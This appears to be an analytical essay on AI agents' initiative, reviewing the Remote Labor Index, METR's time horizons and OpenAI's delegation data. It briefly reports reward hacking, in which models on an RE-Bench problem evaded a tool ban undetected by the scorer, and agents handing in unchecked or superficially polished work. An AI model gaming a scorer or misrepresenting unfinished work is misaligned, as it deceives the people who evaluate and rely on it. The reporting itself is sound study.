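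The index also does not use extra work that some freelancers did. In some projects, the professional's deliverable contains features that the researchers left out of the brief. Evaluators get a note to ignore those features in the human's work, with a reminder that the AI's deliverable should not include them. The freelancer may have added them unasked, which would be initiative, or the client may have requested them in a later message. Ignoring them is fair either way, because the AI was not told about them. Fewer than 20 of the 240 projects have any evaluator note, so the effect on scores must be small.

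An AI gains very little from unrequested improvements, even where there is no note. Evaluators can rate its deliverable as equal to or better than the professional's, but the headline score counts either rating simply as a success. Quality beyond that point affects only a separate Elo rating, which compares AI agents with one another, and only if both agents have completed the project. An agent that added a useful feature to the happiness dashboard would not improve its headline score if the plain version was already acceptable.

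### Three evaluators and a reasonable client

The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the paid professional's. Evaluators read the brief and compare the two deliverables as a reasonable client would. Unlike GDPval's graders, they know which one the human made. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring guides, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

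Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. They must overlook small flaws in an AI's work if the professional's work has similar ones. A judgement takes them 11.4 minutes on average, while GDPval's graders needed an hour or more. The evaluators are faster partly because they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and such flaws were often obvious in 2025.

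The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agreed on which deliverables were good, because they rejected nearly all of them. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The evaluators' comparisons between pairs of AI deliverables are better evidence of a shared standard. When they could choose either deliverable or a draw, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they rarely picked opposite winners.

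The researchers also checked every success themselves and re-examined 50 random projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They found none, which puts the rate of such mistakes below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so evaluators could still have missed more successes than they recorded. It is safe to conclude that agents failed most projects, but small differences between the early models mean little. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among evaluators to fall as AI deliverables improved and their faults became harder to spot.

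### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Manus, an agent made by Butterfly Effect, had the highest score in October 2025, at 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on the cheaper projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 15.8%, although Clark (2026) gave its score as 16.1% in *Import AI 464* when the results came out in July. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

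| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 6 of 240 projects (2.5%) to about 99 in 13 months, so the 2.5% figure is now far below the state of the art.

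Some of the rise up to July came from better working conditions. In 2025, agents that operated a desktop computer had one-hour sessions by default, and generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. They could spend $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety does not report how the 2025 models would have done under these conditions, so the exact share of the improvement due to the models is unknown. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had the new conditions, apart from the difference in budget, so those conditions alone can't explain the gap between them.

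### Why agents failed in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written justifications from roughly 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several of these faults. These reasons for rejecting the work don't support the explanation that AI scored low in 2025 because it could follow instructions but lacked a freelancer's initiative.

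In most of the examples, agents failed to make what the client had plainly described. They drew childish pictures out of simple geometric shapes, gave videos robotic voice-overs and produced floor plans that did not match the sketches supplied. In one set of architectural images, the house looked different from view to view. A freelancer with no initiative, who did only what the brief specified, would have done much better.

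The successes also suggest that a lack of initiative did not cause the failures. Manus completed a project in which the client wanted two "fun" Halloween advertisements with pictures of recipes and the text of a special offer, and left most of the design to the worker. Other agents successfully made sound effects for a retro video game and separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment. A lack of initiative should have hurt agents most where the brief left them the most freedom, but they seem to have done best where they had good tools, such as image generators. The few published examples are not enough to be sure.

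However, the failure categories could hardly have revealed a lack of initiative. The agents had no client to consult and no choice of work, so evaluators couldn't see whether they would ask good questions or notice more useful projects. "Poor quality" might include some cases in which an agent did the minimum, such as a web game that works but has amateurish graphics, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't draw better graphics from one that stopped too early. The 2025 results therefore don't show whether the agents had initiative.

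These failures are more informative about follow-through. Opening a file before sending it would reveal that it was corrupted or empty, and comparing the folder with the brief would reveal a missing 3D model. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had a corrupted file, depending on how much the two categories overlap. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had requested eight minutes, and playing it would have shown that it wasn't finished.

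Mazeika and colleagues say that many failures came from agents being unable to verify their work and correct mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means moving through a model or playing the game. On GDPval, by contrast, GPT-5 could inspect its pages but usually didn't until someone told it to. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was explicitly told to inspect its files with screenshots and check its code for errors, but it still completed only 2.1% of projects. Sonnet was not run without this instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

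### A second agent to check the first

In the July 2026 evaluation, the researchers added a second agent as a critic because, according to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely look at it critically. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improves results, but doesn't say by how much.

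The arrangement makes the system as a whole better at follow-through, at least up to the handover. It is weaker evidence that the worker itself has become more persistent, since people designed the loop that sends it back to revise its work. This may not matter to a client who only wants a good floor plan, and human firms also have editors and inspectors. But the critic is a poor substitute for the client because it has only the project materials to go on. It can point out that the ring has an oval stone when the brief requires a marquise cut, but not that the client finds the band too thick.

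An AI critic may also be poor at telling when work is finished. The Center built an automated judge, an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold so that it matched human evaluators on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. People therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models well, but it accepted far too many deliverables, even with a professional's version to compare. A critic without that version may well make the same mistake.

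A lenient check can miss failures like the one in GPT-5.5's apartment project. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Nobody had suggested using an image generator, but this was not initiative. It did not serve the client's purpose, because a builder cannot take measurements from a picture of a room that doesn't exist in the model.

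### Higher scores on the same briefs

Rising scores don't show that AI has gained initiative since 2025, because the newer models still receive a project chosen by a client, a complete brief and a list of deliverables. A model can improve enormously by getting better at drawing, animation and 3D design. In the Center's examples, the newer models produce smoother animations that match the voice-over better, more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. Even Fable 5's versions of the three projects on display would not have satisfied a client. Its ring, for example, looks good at first but has crude, rounded prongs.

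The rise is good evidence of better planning, and probably of better follow-through before the handover. A model that completes 41% of these projects must often carry a plan through many steps, recover from errors, notice when a file is unusable and make sensible guesses about whatever the brief leaves open, all of which are parts of initiative. But the 41.3% score does not show how often Claude Fable 5.2 would have asked a useful question or told a client that the project was a waste of money. Mazeika and colleagues accept that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded, though they also argue that an AI able to automate all remote work would probably have general abilities.

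Project length does not measure initiative either. If longer projects required more decisions about what was worth doing, and AI was bad at such decisions, its success rate should fall as projects get longer. The Center found that it stayed flat or rose slightly. One explanation is that the brief for a long project can specify what to do as fully as the brief for a short one, so the extra hours go into production. Success also depends heavily on whether the AI has the particular skill. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. For this reason, the Center decided not to calculate a time horizon from the Remote Labor Index.

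## What METR's time horizon measures

METR can calculate a time horizon because AI agents do worse on its tasks as the tasks take people longer, which did not happen on the Remote Labor Index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the time a person needs for a task, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeed at it. The calculation doesn't use the AI's working time, but because METR reports time horizons in minutes or hours, people often read them as the length of time an AI can work alone, despite METR's warning.

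### From human times to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person less than half a minute, and one of these is to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times as fast.

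METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to work under the same conditions as the agents, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in 60 minutes and another in 135, the length is √(60 × 135) = 90 minutes. If a third person gives up after four hours, the length is still 90 minutes.

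The agent then attempts each task several times (about eight in the original paper, six now), and a program scores what it produces. Some tasks are simply pass or fail. For the rest, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A logistic regression turns the agent's passes and failures into a curve:

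p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a function that converts any number into a probability. The regression finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t = h, the logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same formula can take a form that is easier to work out by hand, with the odds of success on the left:

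p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

If the regression gives an agent h = 120 minutes and β = 1, the agent's odds of success on a task are 120 divided by the task's length in minutes.

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | Even | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

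This agent's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% time horizon is h/4^(1/β), because an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

The 80% figure comes from the same h and β, so it is not an independent measurement. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, explained in a January 2026 METR note that getting better at very long tasks can therefore shorten an agent's 80% time horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. Kwa also estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, far more than METR has.

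### Difficulty and working time

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour time horizon might take 30 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. It could also run all night on a task far too hard for it and produce nothing useful. Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labour is work whose steps have to follow one another.

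A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it had put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone deciding whether to give GPT-5 a two-hour task, its results on that kind of task are therefore more informative than its time horizon.

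The same agent can also have very different time horizons in different fields. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. Agents presumably don't become that much worse at persisting and planning when a task requires vision. The time horizon measures these abilities together with the particular skills the tasks need, so its length is only weak evidence of whether an AI has initiative.

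Kwa also warns against giving an AI every task shorter than its time horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. An AI that needed half as many interventions also wouldn't necessarily take up half as much of its supervisor's time, because its remaining failures would probably be more complicated. A time horizon doesn't measure how much work it takes to notice and fix those failures.

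### What a long task leaves to the agent

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, says task length is a useful way to think about AI partly because agents often struggled more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. So METR's longer tasks test planning and follow-through more than its short ones do.

Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it abandoned the task too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Agents therefore lost points on these tasks for poor follow-through. The counts don't establish that o1 was worse at persisting, because it had solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

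A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt at a task, since the agent can usually undo it and try again. The main exception is submitting an answer too early on the HCAST tasks. An agent therefore has good reason to test its work and judge carefully whether it has finished, with no supervisor to send the work back.

Before the agent starts, it receives instructions, usually from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs long, and whatever code, data and documentation it needs. METR has had a person complete every task to confirm that the instructions are sufficient. Because a program scores the result, the task's author must decide in advance what counts as success. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments".

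One 56-minute task is only an apparent exception. The agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from a set of example files. The examples contain everything it needs to do this, whereas the analyst who hears "Customer losses look odd, look into it" can't find out what the head of sales means by studying the files more closely.

The RE-Bench problems give the agent more choice about what to do next. In one, it has to make a script for training a model run as fast as possible without changing what the script does. In another, it has to predict the best design for a model from experiments that each use less than a fiftieth of the computing power the model would need. The agent chooses which experiments to run, decides what each result means for the next one, and judges when further improvement isn't worth the effort. But it can't question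 whether a faster script is worth a day's work, because the score depends only on the script's speed.

Even the shortest tasks include some choices of this kind. A few involve choosing which team at a company should investigate an alert, or how to respond to a request. But somebody has already noticed the alert and listed the possible answers.

| Part of initiative | What METR settles beforehand | What is left for the agent |
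|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | The task and what counts as success | Which approach, fix or experiment to try next |
| Turning an unclear request into a definite task | Nearly all of it, so that a program can score the result | Working out details from examples and documentation |
| Planning the steps | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Consulting other people | There is nobody to consult | Nothing |
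| Follow-through | The pass mark, and an end to the work once the agent submits it | Testing, fixing mistakes and deciding when to submit |

Scoring programs can't always detect reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. METR therefore has people and AI models look for it. On one RE-Bench problem, models sometimes got around a ban on certain programming tools so indirectly that the scoring program couldn't detect it. This took some ingenuity, and nobody told the models to do it, but it wasn't initiative because it didn't serve the purpose they were given.

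Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure gives little information about whether AI could replace a large share of office workers, and METR has said much the same. But Witkin goes too far in arguing that the tasks are so contrived, and the people METR timed so few and unrepresentative, that it is hard to know what we can learn from the measure. Software companies do commission well-specified work, and an agent that can carry a plan through many hours' worth of it has a valuable ability.

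### Longer tasks and a faster trend

By the end of 2025, the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that the suite had too few hard ones left. In January 2026, METR released a new version with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others take.

The new version changed some estimates a lot. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new selection of tasks and to chance. The growth rate also depended on the period measured. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

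The larger suite soon became too easy as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this makes the estimate very uncertain because METR needs both tasks the model can do and enough tasks it can't do to find the point at which it succeeds half the time. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

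METR updated the measure again on 20 November, presenting its latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended tasks, and that the models did worse where the work required judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

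That is about 110 days, between the two more recent rates from January, so it doesn't show that progress has sped up since then. It is still nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling METR first reported.

Two reanalyses from 2026 affect how these numbers should be interpreted. One of them, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, it found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early doublings took less progress, doublings are not all equal steps towards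 longer and more independent work.

The other reanalysis concerns the human times. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and succeeded in 286. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures, partly because their payment system gave people a reason to give up early and move on to another task.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account would make the tasks count as longer and raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person usually differs from another, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour time horizon could become 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's evidence that AI is improving quickly is therefore much stronger than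 its evidence that any particular model's time horizon has reached a working week.

### Insiders and outsiders

The length of a task also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on five issues (short written reports of faults or requests for changes) from one of METR's own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers on the same issues.

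In one issue, a graph-drawing program stopped because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both solutions were good enough to use as they were. Another issue consisted of a title and one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." This describes how a statistical program behaves, but only someone who knows the project can easily tell what to change. A maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 and handed in work that still needed changes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each tried five times and scored zero every time.

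Kwa and colleagues give an example of how context helps a maintainer, who can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, find the right place in the code quickly, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix by knowing the organisation's priorities. The first two mainly save time, but knowing the priorities changes what the maintainer decides to do. Reading the code won't reveal those priorities if nobody has written them down.

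The agents did about as well on these issues as METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than it predicted from the maintainers' times. This fits METR's comparison with a new hire or freelancer. If outsiders generally took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced insiders, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon would succeed half the time on tasks that take an insider between 2.2 and 8 hours. The ratio is probably lower for such long tasks, because an outsider has to learn how a project works only once. Five issues from a single repository are also very little evidence.

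Figures from OpenAI provide a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that estimate, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is at most a few hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats data like these from OpenAI and Google as proof that METR's chart misleads people about what AI can do in real research, and attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

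But if OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who already know their projects, the difference in context alone could explain much of the gap. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the published figures. The distinction matters little to a manager who wants to know how much work AI can take over this month, and OpenAI's figures are the better guide for that. It matters more for predicting what happens next, because missing context may be easier to supply than missing judgement. A company could write down its priorities or let an agent read old emails and meeting notes.

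Kwa and colleagues make a related argument about a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Many new employees have learned enough to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could sustain a month's work might be able to acquire context as they do, and then do work that depends on it. This is plausible for context that can be learned from documents. But new employees also learn by asking colleagues and by making mistakes in front of their boss, and METR's self-contained tasks involve neither.

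### A time horizon of three years

Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours, an AI would need 7.2 doublings to get there, which at 3.6 months each would take a little over two years, until early 2029. Trends like this may not last, but the possibility makes a question that Kwa raised in January 2026 somewhat more urgent. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or whether it could do the whole job independently. Kwa answered that there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks that involved repeated interaction with a person.

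Suppose an engineer spends three years replacing a hospital's booking system and meets the project manager once a week, or about 150 times in all. At some meetings the manager simply approves the engineer's work. At others, the engineer learns that the nurses hate the new screen, that the budget has shrunk, or that the hospital is merging with another one and will need to combine two sets of records. If an AI could replace the engineer but still needed all 150 meetings, the manager would keep most of the responsibility for noticing when the plan should change. If the AI could do the whole job independently, it would have to find out about such things itself and decide how to respond.

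METR's agents can work without feedback from a manager because the instructions settle the goal and nothing happens during the task to change it. The lack of feedback is therefore not a reason to think the measure favours the more independent reading. METR's environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Completing a three-year task built in the same way would show that an AI could work towards a fixed goal for a very long time, but not whether it could make good use of a manager's comments or do without them when the goal changed.

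Cotra points to two such projects, a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). Each would take a person weeks or months. AI agents have written both, and the results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. A C compiler is an unusually convenient project, however, because C has a published standard and anyone can test the compiler on existing programs. Nobody has to work out what users want, and events such as a hospital merger won't change the standard.

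## What happens when goals and success are less clear

Most commissioned work lies between the C compiler, which has a published standard, and the hospital booking system, whose requirements may change before anyone uses it. Several groups have measured how well AI systems do as goals become vaguer or success becomes harder to check. The systems usually do worse, but a vague goal is only one of several possible reasons.

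### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect within METR's own tasks. They listed 16 features they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, especially for AI agents. Two contractors and one researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

Some of the messiness features make the goal less clear. A task gets a point, for instance, if the agent has to respect requirements that the instructions only imply. The instructions might ask for a good small language model and set a target for its accuracy, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word could hit the target and still be useless. Many of the features, such as a limited supply of guesses or an opponent who exploits weak play, make work harder even when the goal is clear, so messiness only partly overlaps with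 initiative.

| Part of initiative | Messiness features that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to work on | None |
| Turning an unclear request into a definite task | Unstated requirements, hidden details of the scoring |
| Planning the steps | Limited resources, irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, a need to gather information |
| Consulting other people | None, though one feature is coordinating with other agents or services in real time |
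| Follow-through | No way to check the answer during the task, effects that are hard to trace to a cause |

On the HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8.1 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. For tasks that take a person two hours, agents would succeed about 32 percentage points less often on one with six messy features than on one with two. Kwa and colleagues warn that this estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because they picked features they already thought gave current models trouble.

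None of the tasks was very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 and the highest was 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional point kept lowering the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, a task with a score of 12 would have a success rate 71 percentage points below that of the average task. Most of the agents had success rates below 71% to begin with, so the effect can't stay linear that far out, and these results give no usable estimate for work like a research paper.

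Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. One likely reason is that the improvements Kwa and colleagues found in newer models, such as better reasoning and recovery from mistakes, help with almost any task. Another is that even the messier tasks had written instructions and were mostly scored automatically. Progress could still be slower on much messier work.

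A gain of 40 percentage points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month. By this rough estimate, one extra messy feature lowered agents' success rate about as much as six months of progress raised it, and AI would reach any given success rate about two years later on tasks with four more such features. That delay matters much more for deciding what to delegate today than for planning the next 20 years.

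### Looking things up too late

Kwa and colleagues also had people read many of the agents' attempts. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an API, a set of commands through which one program controls another. Agents typically began by guessing the commands and opened the file only after a guess failed. In another task, agents had to read a file without knowing how its text was encoded, and they tried one encoding after another. A standard command would have identified the encoding immediately, but Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run it.

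These agents were not proactive in Frese and Fay's sense, because they waited for the error message. Some of them finished the task anyway, so a success rate would not show this weakness. The agents also had trouble telling whether their answers were right when nothing in the task checked them. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, they had to work out a hidden mathematical function, and every query carried a penalty. All these observations come from models released by early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

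Making a task less clear doesn't always lower an agent's success rate. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a collection of research documents and asked how many tasks the best agent had completed "according to the AR report". They then made a messier version, in which the files and folders had meaningless names and the instructions didn't name the report, only asking o1 to find the answer somewhere in the collection. People took 24 minutes on the original and 53 on the messier version, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

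In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the real name was "ARA report", and guessed. A worker with initiative would have suspected that the name was wrong. When o1 had no name to search for, it looked more widely and did better, though there were only about a hundred attempts in all, so chance could explain the improvement. In GDPval's experiment with shortened prompts, by contrast, GPT-5 did worse with less detail, but a detailed request helps only if the details are right.

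### Work that an expert has to grade

A scoring program can check only what its author thought of in advance. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real issues from one of METR's code repositories, they had people grade each solution as if a colleague had submitted it. This is holistic scoring, or judging work by whether an expert would accept it as it stands.

The models in that trial are now very old, but their failures are informative. One issue required simple comments in ten files of code. A maintainer finished it in about five minutes, but the models failed all 30 attempts. They did consistently manage to add a missing step that created a folder. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors often didn't know the repository's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project.

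Judging the solutions also required context. The maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88% to 91%, while the contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. The maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per solution compared with the contractors' 8. A company that gives this kind of work to AI therefore still needs someone who knows the project well enough to recognise a good result, even if that person no longer does the work.

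METR went further in its November 2026 update, with tasks that depend mostly on good judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, models in one task designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation requires much more initiative than fixing a bug. The designer has to decide which ability is worth testing, invent tasks that need it and find a way to tell success from failure. METR had already chosen the project, but the model had to turn a broad request into a specific evaluation. Scoring philosophical arguments involves no initiative, but it tests whether a model can recognise good work without an answer key, which a worker must be able to do to choose between projects or know when to stop.

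METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both findings can be true. If the bar stands for competence, an evaluation can pass it and still not be useful to METR because it tests something METR already measures or doesn't care about.

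The usual explanation for the lag is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where nobody can define success or where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If this is right, initiative is harder to train for the same reason it is harder to benchmark. But Opus 5.5's improvement is evidence that these abilities are advancing. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

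### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

Evaluations like these are small because experts have to grade them. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI avoided this limit by using an AI classifier to assess its researchers' ordinary sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the agent succeeded. The results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes a larger share of the vague work than of the clear work, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an idea was good.

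From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI gives figures for monitoring and launching training runs and for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports three broader categories, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, adds two more types.

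| Type of work | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

The pattern doesn't fit the idea that agents fail mainly because goals are vague. Agents did worst on code that serves models, even though such code usually has a fairly clear purpose, which is to run quickly and correctly. Monitoring may need less initiative than it seems to, because although problems can appear without warning, a researcher has told the agent to watch the run and often what to watch for. The 79% is good evidence that agents can handle an important part of follow-through when somebody assigns it to them.

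The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing serving code, and monitoring grew from a fifth of these tasks to half, the combined success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even though the agents were no better. OpenAI's September report shows notable growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August. But it also says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would push the success rate down. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

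In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The agent may have lacked context and needed a missing fact, or it may have lacked follow-through and needed to be sent back to fix something it should have noticed. A count of interventions doesn't distinguish the two.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that begins with deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share. Planning takes fewer words than programming, so its share of the output understates its importance. The small share also doesn't show that agents are bad at planning, because researchers may prefer to do it themselves. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

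Researchers' own accounts are more direct evidence. According to Infobae, they said agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review. The staff who do pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another came up with the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

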